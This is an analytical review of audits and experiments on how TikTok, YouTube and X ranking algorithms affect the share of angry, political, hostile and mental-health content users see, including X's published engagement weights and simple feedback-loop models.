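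The wording of the search affected the kind of mental health content recommended but had almost no effect on the amount, which was about 45% for both groups of accounts that kept watching it. Potentially harmful videos made up 27% of what these accounts saw after a search about distress and 18% after a search for help. (The appendix also lists rates of about 42% for recommendations alone. Those can't be right if the overall figures are, because searches supplied only 14 of the nearly 300 videos per account.) Harmful videos were not always negative in tone. One of the largest categories, "toxic positivity", covers cheerful clips that dismiss real distress, and software that scores only tone would probably count many of those as positive.

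A search without any watching afterwards seems to have even less effect. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) had accounts in France, Italy and Sweden scroll, search for terms such as "casino", "fights" and "restrictive diets", and scroll again. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful, but the feed afterwards was within a few percentage points of its earlier level. Saffari and Pierri conclude that searching, rather than recommendations, is the main route to harmful content. But their accounts moved on after a second or less, which gave TikTok hardly any watch time to learn from. The accounts also did not search for self-harm or depression, so the study provides little evidence about what TikTok would recommend to a distressed teenager who stops to watch.

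### Why anger grew in one YouTube audit and fell in others

On YouTube Shorts, Cakmak and colleagues found less anger and more joy after a political video, while Habib and Nithyanand found more anger. The video format can't fully explain this difference, because when Dagtas and colleagues followed suggestions beside long videos, anger also fell and joy rose, though more slowly than on Shorts. They took this as evidence that the algorithm actively reduces content that makes people angry.

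The important difference between the audits is how the next video was chosen. The browser in the Shorts audit played whichever video came next, and Dagtas and colleagues took the top five suggestions regardless of emotion. Habib and Nithyanand's angry accounts always picked the angriest of 20 videos.

A single recommender could produce both results. Suppose it doesn't use the viewer's history, and the average anger of its suggestions is 30% of the way from the usual level to the current video's level. Suppose also that anger within each list follows a bell curve with a spread of one standard deviation. The angriest of 20 suggestions will then be about 1.87 standard deviations above the list's average. The table shows the average anger of the suggestions for two viewers, in standard deviations above the usual level.

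| Suggestions after | Starts with a very angry video (2.0), takes what comes | Starts with an ordinary video (0), picks the angriest of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First video | 0.60 | 0 |
| Second video | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Third video | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Fourth video | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Many videos | 0 | 0.80 |

The recommender in this example neither suppresses nor promotes anger, yet anger almost disappears for one viewer and settles at a high level for the other. If the starting video was less joyful than usual, as the South China Sea videos were, joy would rise for the viewer who watches whatever is recommended.

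The 30% is an assumption. The second viewer would settle at 0.47 with 20% and at 1.25 with 40%, and all four of the gaps Habib and Nithyanand measured for anger fall within that range. The example also fits their finding that most of the gap was there almost from the start. It can't explain slow growth over 100 steps or the angrier suggestions for fixed news videos, so the history must have had some effect too.

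Habib and Nithyanand's control accounts chose at random, so they should resemble the browsers in the other audits. Anger in their recommendations rose by 0.002 per step and negative tone by 0.004. But these accounts had started from workouts, games, news and random videos, many of which were probably less angry than the average recommendation, so a return to the average would mean a small rise in anger. The audits that found falling anger had mostly started from a territorial dispute.

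Few people always pick the angriest video, and hardly anyone on YouTube accepts every suggestion without looking at it. *AutoLike* (2025) is even further from ordinary use, because it uses a program that learns which interactions bring an account the most of a chosen kind of content. In the example above, a viewer who picks the angriest of 20 suggestions one time in five, and otherwise picks at random, would settle at about 0.16 standard deviations above the usual level, a fifth of the effect of picking the angriest every time.

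## How much political and hostile content does ranking add?

On Twitter and X, ranked feeds have contained slightly more politics than chronological ones and, in relative terms, much more anger and hostility. In two studies, political posts were 8% and 14% more common in the ranked feed. In the second study, toxic posts were 39% more common and polarising posts were 32% more common. These figures don't measure change over time.

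### What the comparison isolates

When researchers collect a person's ranked and chronological feeds at about the same time, differences between them can't be explained by whom the person follows or what is in the news. They come from the platform, which reorders posts, leaves some out and adds posts by strangers. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) found in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* that users did not follow 53% of the accounts in their ranked feeds from February 2023. The figure was 39% in the chronological feeds, which include strangers because people retweet them.

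The comparison can't show a trend because both feeds come from the same moment. Comparing results across studies doesn't help much either. The 8% comes from real users in 2023, while the 14% comes from new accounts run by a language model just after the 2024 election. The two studies also define "political" differently, so the gap between the figures isn't evidence that X's ranking became more political.

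A difference between the feeds also doesn't show that ranking exploits people's impulses. Someone who follows a senator may really prefer the senator's angriest posts but have no way to ask for only those. Milli and colleagues therefore asked people which posts they wanted.

### Anger, hostility and what readers wanted

Between 11 and 27 February 2023, researchers had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline. The extension covered the page while it saved them so that nobody read the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed each user both sets in random order and asked questions about every tweet. Users could take part once in each of four waves, and took part 1,730 times in total.

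| Ranked compared with chronological | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed | +0.22 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
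| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. In the ranked timeline, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one. For hostility towards the other side, the shares were 46% and 38%. So most of the anger in the political tweets in these people's timelines was there without ranking.

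Readers felt more anger, sadness and anxiety after reading the ranked tweets, but also more happiness (0.12). Milli and colleagues had correctly predicted the extra happiness, reasoning that platforms keep the rankings that bring people back, but had wrongly predicted less anger.

The ranked timeline raised the share of political tweets that came from the reader's political opponents from 11% to 16%, and the share from the reader's own side from 48% to 50%. It also left readers with a worse opinion of their opponents.

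The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets they had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. This timeline contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked one.

The new timeline was also more one-sided. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing the other side's tweets, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the timeline had just as many tweets that readers wanted and far less divisive content, without the shift towards their own side. That is encouraging, but the pool was only 20 tweets, half of them picked by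 the engagement ranking. Nobody used the new timeline, so the exercise can't show how it would have changed what people wanted or whom they followed.

The study did not track how the mix of content changed over time. Its four waves fell within 17 days, and the main results pool them. People who took part more than once provided repeated measurements, but 17 days is a short period for an established account.

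### Activists gain and news outlets lose

Efstratiou and colleagues reused these February 2023 timelines to find out whose tweets gained visibility. About 77% of the participants leaned left, so the researchers matched all 188 right-leaning ones with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared in the chronological timelines of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked timelines of 179. The Associated Press appeared in 52 people's chronological timelines and 12 people's ranked ones, and the *New York Times* in 56 and 23.

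Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. To find out why, the researchers fitted a regression to 2,667 accounts. Accounts gained more visibility if Musk had replied to or retweeted them, or if more of their tweets stirred up conflict, and lost visibility if they posted more links. With these factors held constant, leaning right made no difference.

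Efstratiou and colleagues infer that right-leaning accounts benefited from how they behaved rather than from their politics. The regression supports this, but it does not show that politics had no effect in general, because left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones after the same adjustments. The causes are also uncertain, since Musk may have replied to accounts because the ranking had already made them prominent. The conflict labels came from a language model and matched one researcher's reading of 200 tweets only moderately well.

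When the regression held conflict constant, accounts that posted more political tweets lost visibility. But political accounts also tended to post more conflict, so a ranking that favoured conflict could still fill a feed with politics. It would not promote political posts that contained no conflict.

This study reanalyzes one snapshot, so it adds neither a new date nor independent evidence of what ranking did. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides both. It reports a later experiment with 4,965 active X users in the United States in the summer of 2023. A browser extension saved the first 100 posts of both feeds for 784 of them before the experiment and 599 after it.

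| Share of posts | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Almost every account in the study was a news outlet, an activist or an entertainer. News outlets' share fell by about 15 points, while entertainers' rose by nine and activists' by six. The total share of political posts therefore hardly changed, but less of the politics came from news outlets and more from activists. Conservative and liberal activists each gained about three points. Among posts overall, conservative posts increased more, by 20% compared with 3% for liberal posts, after adjustment for differences between users.

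Links may explain part of the loss for news, because news outlets mostly post links to their articles. In the February data, heavy use of links was associated with the largest loss of visibility among the kinds of media the researchers examined. A rule or learned tendency that made links less visible would also make news less visible, even if it did not target news.

Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Some of that gap exists because the newest posts have had little time to collect likes, but ranking also selects for popularity. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, measured likes weeks after publication and found that ranking reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by 88%. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study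 shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the conservative tilt arose because the algorithm promoted engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative in that place and year. If he is right, the tilt could shift or reverse as the news changes, even if X's code stays the same.

### How the effect differs between left and right

In November 2024, Morosini and colleagues ran language-model agents on X with fixed political outlooks, so they could test whether ranking affects left-leaning and right-leaning users differently. They planned 1,120 accounts across 14 personas, eight left-leaning and six right-leaning, but X's verification checks stopped many at registration and they used only 826. These accounts saw more than 200,000 posts.

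| Content | Share of chronological feed | Change in ranked feed, all agents | Left-leaning agents | Right-leaning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +18% | +9% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | (−6%) | (−1%) | −17% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | (−4%) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |

Figures in brackets are not statistically significant. A post counted as polarising if it set social groups against each other in moral terms, such as by blaming one for harming another.

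Political posts increased the most in percentage points, by 5.4. Right-leaning posts accounted for 3.5 of those points, and neutral political posts accounted for most of the rest. Toxic posts had the largest relative increase but gained only about 1.5 points, because there were few of them to begin with.

Ranking added right-leaning posts at nearly the same rate for left-leaning and right-leaning agents. That doesn't look like personalisation, which should have given left-leaning agents more left-leaning posts. Right-leaning agents, however, saw a more one-sided feed with ranking than in chronological order.

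The 80% rise in toxic posts for left-leaning agents is one of the hardest figures to interpret, because the published tables don't give each group's share of toxic posts in the chronological feed. If that share was 2% for left-leaning agents and 6% for right-leaning ones, the shares in the ranked feed would be 3.6% and about 5.8%, and right-leaning agents would still see more toxicity. The margins of error are also less reliable than they look, because there were only six right-leaning personas.

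Engagement with opponents could explain the difference. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* proposes that Democrats reply to posts that offend their values and that X then shows them more such posts. The agents could not write replies, but they opened the replies to 57% of the posts they processed, which may have sent X a similar signal.

### Did the amplification change with time?

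Morosini and colleagues did check whether amplification changed as the accounts aged, though only by averaging over longer and longer periods.

| Change in ranked feed | Day 1 | First week | First two weeks | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | +13% | +15% | +14% | +14% |
| Right-leaning | +30% | +24% | +23% | +23% |
| Left-leaning | −22% | (−6%) | (−6%) | (−6%) |
| Toxic | +38% | +43% | +39% | +39% |
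| Polarising | +48% | +33% | +33% | +32% |

The extra share of polarising posts was largest on the first day, at 48%, and averaged 33% over the first week. The weekly figure includes the first day, so if every day counts equally, the other six averaged about 30%. The ranked feed apparently started out more polarising, relative to the chronological feed, than it was once X had some data on the account. The margins of error for the first day and the first week overlap, so chance may account for part of the fall.

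The researchers take the later stability as a sign that reading one feed did not affect the other, since such an influence should have kept making the two more alike. But the influence could have acted quickly. If reading both feeds for a day makes them more alike within that day, a fall after day 1 is to be expected. The two-week and whole-run columns also rest on much the same data, because the median account was active for only 12 days.

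The political share of both feeds could change a lot while the ratio between them stayed the same. If both shares halved in the weeks after the election, ranking would still amplify politics by 14%. Something like this may well have happened, since the audit began on election day, and the daily shares in the researchers' records could show whether it did.

The agents also followed only 13 new accounts between them in more than 240,000 recorded actions, so their chronological feeds drew on practically the same accounts throughout. Real users can change their feeds by following people they discover in a ranked feed, and Gauthier and colleagues found that this can matter more than the ranking itself.

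### How follows outlast the algorithm

Before the 2023 experiment, about a quarter of the participants used X's chronological feed and the rest used the ranked one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for an average of seven weeks. For people who had been using the chronological feed, assignment to the ranked feed meant turning the algorithm on.

By the end, 11.7% of the people in this group followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of similar people who had stayed on the chronological feed. After seven weeks with the algorithm, this group's chronological feeds also contained a larger share of posts by conservative accounts. The share was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the other group's chronological feeds, which implies about 24% compared with 15%. These posts appeared because of whom people followed, not because ranking had chosen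 them, and no such difference had existed before the experiment.

A few follows can produce a change of that size. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, 15 of them conservative, and each account posts once a day. The ranked feed shows the user a post about immigration by a conservative activist they don't follow. The user follows that activist and, over the next few weeks, two similar ones. If each of the three posts four times a day, conservative accounts supply 27 of 112 daily posts, or 24%, up from 15%. Switching off the algorithm removes posts by accounts the user doesn't follow, but the three activists' posts stay in the feed until the user unfollows them.

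Nine points is about three times the direct effect of ranking on conservative posts. The comparison is rough because one figure counts posts by conservative accounts and the other counts posts with conservative content. The nine-point estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only about 140 of the people who ran the extension after the experiment had started on the chronological feed, assuming their initial settings were split as in the full sample.

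Switching the ranking off reverses only part of the change in what people see. Gauthier and colleagues moved some participants who had started on the ranked feed to the chronological feed. After seven weeks, these participants followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who had stayed on the ranked feed, and the conservative share of what they saw had not changed significantly. Posts from news outlets, however, came back in large numbers.

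The researchers did not observe anyone switching the algorithm on and then off, so persistence is an inference from two groups of people. Those groups may differ because people had to choose the chronological feed deliberately. The ranked feed was the default, so many of the people who "switched it on" had probably used it before. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over a longer period.

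Seven weeks with the algorithm also moved participants towards conservative positions on several current issues, and removing it for the same period did not move them back. Gauthier and colleagues think Meta's 2020 experiment, which only switched ranking off, may have found no effect on political attitudes because people kept following the same accounts.

This is the only one of the four studies that measured how feeds changed against a randomised comparison group. It measured them only twice, so it can show the net change after seven weeks but not whether that change came in the first few days or built up steadily.

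### Can a chronological feed still serve as a baseline?

The 2023 experiment gives an idea of how much net drift can miss when new follows change the chronological feed too. Suppose a user's chronological feed goes from 15% to 24% conservative, as above, and the ranked feed is always 3 points higher, going from 18% to 27%. The ranked feed has drifted by 9 points, but subtracting the chronological feed's drift gives a net drift of zero. Amplification also stays at 3 points. The chronological feeds of a randomly assigned group that never used the ranked feed would have stayed at about 15%, and a comparison with them would give the full 9 points.

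A chronological feed can be politically tilted from the first day. The language-model agents chose whom to follow from X's own page of suggested accounts. More than half of the personas leaned left, yet their chronological feeds contained over twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones. X's suggestions, the Republican victory that week or the posting habits of the followed accounts may have caused this. Measuring amplification against such a feed leaves out any tilt that came from the choice of accounts.

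People's own choices also shape the chronological feed, so the platform isn't responsible for everything in it. Efstratiou and colleagues found that participants with similar politics had more accounts in common in their chronological timelines than in their ranked ones, so the ranked feed was less sorted by party.

A person's current chronological feed is a reasonable baseline for a snapshot, as long as readers understand that the result shows what ranking adds today, on top of anything it has already changed. Measuring drift requires a better baseline. One option is to randomly assign people to ranked or chronological feeds over a longer period. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment on the social network Bluesky with a chronological control group. A cheaper option would be to save each participant's list of follows on the first day and keep rebuilding the chronological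 feed from that list. News and changes in what those accounts post would still affect both feeds and cancel out, while any new follows would count as part of the drift.

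## Which engagement signals change the mix?

On X, replies seem to bring more hostile posts into feeds than any other signal. People often reply to posts they object to, and X gives a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. On TikTok, watch time appears to matter most. If the recommender builds each new feed from the responses to the last one, even a small difference in how people respond could change the mix a lot.

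### How a small difference compounds

Suppose 10% of a user's feed is angry, and the user responds to 6% of the angry posts and 4% of the others. The response could be a like, a reply or a few extra seconds of watching. In a feed of 1,000 posts, the 100 angry ones get 6 responses and the other 900 get 36, so angry posts get 6 of the 42 responses, or 14.3%. If the recommender fills the next feed in proportion to responses, 14.3% of it will be angry. Two more rounds raise the share to 20% and then 27.3%.

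If $p_t$ is the angry share in round $t$, and $a$ and $b$ are the response rates for angry and other posts, the next share is:

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{a\,p_t}{a\,p_t + b\,(1 - p_t)}$$

Each round multiplies the ratio of angry posts to other posts by $a/b$, which is 1.5 here. The ratio goes from 1:9 to 1:6, then 1:4, then 3:8. After ten rounds, angry posts would make up more than 86% of the feed, and eventually all of it.

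Exploration prevents this. Suppose the recommender fills only 80% of the slots according to responses and takes the other 20% from a pool that is always 10% angry:

$$p_{t+1} = 0.8 \times \frac{0.06\,p_t}{0.06\,p_t + 0.04\,(1 - p_t)} + 0.2 \times 0.1$$

The angry share now reaches 42% after ten rounds and settles at 50%. At that level, angry posts get 60% of the responses. Of every 100 slots, the 80 filled according to responses contain 48 angry posts and the 20 filled from the pool contain 2, so the share stays at 50%. The result depends heavily on the amount of exploration. The share settles at 74% when 10% of slots are filled from the pool, and at 21% when 40% are.

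The model assumes that users' response rates never change, although someone who has just read ten angry posts may be tired of them. It also assumes that creators supply as many angry posts as the recommender needs, that every response counts the same and that users never give negative feedback. A round has no fixed length, so the model doesn't show whether the change takes an hour or a month. Real recommenders also sort posts by score instead of sharing out slots in proportion. If angry posts always scored slightly higher, sorting could fill a feed with them immediately.

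Real feeds have looked more like the version with exploration. Political content levelled off in the TikTok accounts run by Pecher and colleagues, even though those accounts liked every political video that matched their stance. On X, Morosini and colleagues found that the amplification of polarising posts did not grow after the first day. However, their agents could open replies but not write them, so they never sent the signal most likely to start such a loop on X.

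### The weights X has published

Twitter first published its engagement weights in 2023. A like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. The formula apparently left out dwell time, the time a user pauses on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes this as good news, because people can't help staring at some content they would never repost.

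X released new code in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes this version as judging relevance without manual categories or predetermined rules. The May 2026 release still lacked the numerical weights, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, but showed that X now predicted dwell time, both as a yes-or-no event and as a duration. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the working weights on 13 August.

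| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual | – | 20 | 20 |
| Reply that the author then answers | 75 | – | – |
| Copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Each second of dwell time | apparently none | 0.004 | – |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

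Mutuals are two people who follow each other, and a dash means the sources give no figure. Most of the August figures come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code. The December figures, and the August one for "not interested", come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user called Mick about the latest release. Both writers used AI to read the code. They give the same weights for a report, a copied link and a reply to a mutual's original post, which is some reassurance. Their weights for a like differ, but they read releases almost four months apart.

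*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities. The probability that a given viewer will report a post is usually tiny, and rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. Some people divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

X has replaced its prediction model, and the new one may produce higher or lower probabilities, so the drop in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 does not show that replies matter less than they did in 2023. Comparing weights within one version is safer. In August 2026, a given chance of a reply counted ten times as much as the same chance of a like.

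The weights can determine whether a feedback loop raises or lowers the share of angry posts. Suppose angry posts get likes from 3% of viewers and replies from 1%, while other posts get likes from 5% and replies from 0.5%. If likes and replies counted equally, angry posts would score 0.04 and other posts 0.055, and one round of the feedback model would cut the angry share from 10% to 7.5%. With the August weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, angry posts score 0.065 and other posts 0.05, so the angry share rises from 10% to 12.6%, even though people respond to angry posts less often.

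If X puts the predicted seconds of dwell time into the weighted sum without rescaling them, a post that people stare at could easily outrank one that they would like. Dwell time has a small weight in the table, and it takes 125 seconds to add as much as a certain like. But the sum uses the probability of a like, and a 5% chance adds only 0.025, less than the 0.04 from ten seconds of expected dwell time.

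Negative feedback lowers a post's score. With the August weights, a 6% chance of a reply adds 0.30, and a 0.7% chance of "not interested" cancels it. An infuriating post could raise both probabilities, so a high chance of a reply doesn't guarantee it a place in the feed. Mick describes the penalty for "not interested" as growing with each release, and the weight did go from −43.2 to −55.72 between August and December. But the weight of a like grew faster, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79.

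X also multiplies the total scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, so a stranger's post needs a score a third higher to compete with an original post from an account the user follows. Each further post by the same author loses more of its score, and a final reshuffle spaces out similar posts. The August code does little explicit exploration. It can lift one little-seen post to about 15th or 16th place in a feed of 35, or about 3% of the slots. If this were the only source of variety, the angry share in the feedback model would settle at 92%.

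These changes may not appear immediately because X can reuse a pool of scored posts for three minutes. An auditor who replies to a post and refreshes at once may see no effect.

The published weights don't show which posts the model predicts people will reply to. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that preferences visible in earlier code are now inside the trained model, and that the model has learned that populist and right-wing posts attract attention. That is plausible, but checking it would require the model's predictions for a large sample of real posts.

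### Why people reply to posts that clash with their values

A like usually means approval, but a reply can also be an objection. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein and colleagues, August 2026) examined whether this difference could explain what X amplifies.

Researchers recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024. The sample matched the country's population in ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant completed a questionnaire on 19 personal values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature, and installed a browser extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. A language model then labelled the values each post expressed.

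The main analysis estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the For You feed, using only posts by accounts that the participants followed. Posts that expressed rule-following, tradition or the security of society were more likely to appear, while posts about caring, dependability, concern for others or nature were less likely to.

The researchers then calculated how well these patterns matched each user's own values. A correlation of 1 would mean the values had the same order as in the user's answers, and −1 would mean the opposite order.

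| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values amplified by ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but ranking favoured posts that fitted those values less well. Across all users, the correlation between amplification and fit with the user's values was −0.15. A second study again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) and one close to zero for Republicans (0.04). Users did not fully notice this. When asked what the algorithm amplified, both groups gave answers that slightly matched their own values.

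Epstein and colleagues explain the result for replies by the confrontation effect (Mochon and Schwartz, 2024), a tendency to engage with posts from the other side in order to argue. Someone who cares about nature might like a photograph of a restored wetland and reply to a post that mocks its cost. Reposting the second post would spread it to their own followers, so people have good reason to repost only what they approve of.

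Replies were much less closely tied to people's values than likes and reposts were. On average, Democrats' replies clashed slightly with their values, while Republicans' replies slightly matched theirs, so the results don't show that people generally reply to what they hate.

The sample of replies was also very small. The extension recorded engagement for 24 hours, and the researchers could analyse 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions. If that percentage applies to those 961 events, the comparison between Democrats and Republicans is based on about 65 replies.

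### An inferred loop

Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats reply to posts they disagree with, X responds by showing them more such posts, and they reply again. The study did not measure whether this happened. It collected each user's feeds first and recorded engagement over the next 24 hours, so the recorded replies can't have influenced the recorded feeds. The researchers had to assume that users had engaged in much the same way before their feeds were collected. They call the results consistent with a confrontation effect and ask for experiments to test it.

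The weight of replies is uncertain too. The paper relies on the 2023 figure, which made a reply worth up to 27 likes, but X had not published the weights it was using in autumn 2024.

The same data suggest another explanation that doesn't depend on a personal loop. Posts with many likes, reposts and replies across the platform tended to express values closer to those of Republicans. If X simply promotes what is popular with everyone, Democrats will see more posts that clash with their values, even if they never reply. Comparing Democrats who reply often with those who never reply would help separate the two explanations, because a personal loop should give the frequent repliers feeds that clash more with their values.

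Some accounts of the study go further than its results. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a feed that "quickly grows misaligned", although the researchers did not compare different points in time. It also says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but over nine-tenths of interactions in the data were likes and reposts, which mostly went to posts that fitted people's values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) treats the posts as ragebait, meaning they were designed to make people angry. The study measured values, and a calm post praising tradition can clash with a reader's values without being designed to anger anyone.

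*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no relation between engagement and values. Participants chose which values they wanted in their feeds, and the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with X's order. That suggests a ranking unrelated to people's values, while a correlation of −0.15 suggests one slightly opposed to them. Both results could be correct, because sorting posts within a feed is a different task from selecting posts for it.

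### X's reply and the change of July 2026

X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied to the story on X that the algorithm's preference for replies was "no longer true". He said the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of ragebait in feeds, and the company had known that angry replies led people to see more of it. He said X therefore gave the reply predictor a 15-fold boost for friends' posts in July, which reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, or roughly 90%.

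The first half of this reply is important evidence because Bier had run the product and had access to its internal data. He confirmed, but did not defend, what Epstein and colleagues could only infer, that angry replies brought people more of the same content.

Bier gave no data to support the reduction he claimed. He did not explain how X defined or counted ragebait, which users it had examined, or what the figures were before and after the change. The claim might be based on a careful experiment on millions of accounts or on an informal look at a week of data.

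The code released on 13 August documents the boost as an addition, not a multiplier. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the post is an original post by a mutual. This makes the weight 20, four times the usual weight, not 15 times. Bier may have misdescribed the added 15 as a multiplier, or X may have changed the setting between July and August. Other posts kept the reply weight of 5, ten times the weight of a like, so X still favoured replies.

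Such a boost could reduce ragebait without penalising it. In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday post and a 2% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 2% chance of liking a stranger's insulting post and a 6% chance of replying to it.

| | Before the boost | After the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday post | 0.05 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.15 | 0.05 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.45 |
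| Stranger's insulting post | (0.01 + 0.06 × 5) × 0.75 = 0.23 | 0.23 |

The insulting post keeps its score but drops below the friend's post. The ranking changes this way only if the user has mutuals who post often and whose posts the user is likely to answer. Someone who follows politicians and newspapers, few of which follow back, would see little change. The boost also applies to a friend's angry post about politics, since the reply weight is the same whatever the tone of the expected reply.

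A 90% reduction would require friends' posts to replace nine of every ten ragebait posts. The nearest thing to an outside measurement is one user's feed, described in *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026). Accounts the user followed supplied 27% of the posts in April and 37% of the first 300 after the July change. Strangers' posts therefore fell from 73% to 63% of the feed, a relative drop of 14%. If ragebait came only from strangers and fell in proportion, it would also have dropped by 14%. It could have fallen further if it had mostly ranked just above the friends' posts that replaced it. Other users quoted in the same post described feeds almost entirely of mutuals, so the effect may have varied widely.

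Reports from July described the change in several ways:

- Bier announced it as a small tweak to show people's posts to more of their mutuals. He explained that this data had been missing from the algorithm, so friends appeared less often among the replies to a post, and the reply section felt like a "battleground" full of strangers.
- Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, quoted that announcement but described the effect more broadly, as showing people more posts from the profiles they follow.
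- Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, described a boost for a user's replies in friends' comment sections.

The August code supports the first description. The boost applies to original posts, not replies, and only when the two accounts follow each other. Friends would still appear more often among the replies, because they would see more of each other's posts and have more chances to reply. X may also have changed the order of replies under a post, but that list would be separate from the For You feed.

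None of these July descriptions mentions ragebait in the feed. Bier first presented the reduction in August, in response to coverage of Epstein's study. X may have discovered a useful side effect, or it may have intended the reduction all along and chosen not to announce it.

In December, X was still changing how it treats replies. Mick reports that X labels posts that seem to push people to reply, and says that predicted replies to a labelled post add nothing to its score. X added the labels on 19 November, initially switched off, and the ranking system now looks them up for the top 200 candidates. The public code doesn't include the last switch, so nobody outside X can confirm that the rule is active. The rule may also miss much of what concerned Epstein and colleagues, because a politician's speech can provoke thousands of angry replies without asking for any, unlike a post that says "Reply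 with your favourite film".

### Watch time, likes, follows and skips on TikTok and YouTube

Researchers estimate the effect of a signal on TikTok and YouTube by running accounts that differ in only one kind of behaviour. Many audits combine several signals instead, as Pecher and colleagues did on TikTok.

| Signal | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Watching chosen videos for longer | Strongest signal in the latest comparison | Clear effect on Shorts for broad topics, uncertain for long videos |
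| Liking | Possibly ignored when bots do it | No separate result |
| Following or subscribing | Strongest in the original tests, no apparent effect in the web rerun | No separate result |
| Skipping | Large fall in the skipped topic | Tested only together with longer watching |

Mosnar and colleagues came closest to isolating each signal on TikTok. They reran earlier experiments and found that watching mattered most. However, their bots used the website, and TikTok seems to have ignored some of the bots' likes and follows. A real person who follows a creator in the phone app might get a very different response.

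A feed can change a lot without likes. In Amnesty International's test, watching and skipping were enough to fill three feeds with mental health content.

Jamie and colleagues provide the best estimate of how watching compares with skipping. After a week, mental health videos and similar content made up about 42% of what their accounts were shown if they lingered on it, about 17% if they gave every video the same time, and about 10% if they skipped it. Compared with equal viewing time, lingering raised the share by 25 percentage points and skipping lowered it by only 7, so skipping seems to have a much weaker effect.

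Labelling errors probably explain part of that difference. If the software wrongly flagged 8% of unrelated videos, as its test results suggest, the true shares were nearer 37%, 10% and 2%. Lingering would then have multiplied the share by almost four, and skipping would have divided it by more than four. The 2% is very uncertain, but skipping could have changed the share by about as large a factor as lingering did.

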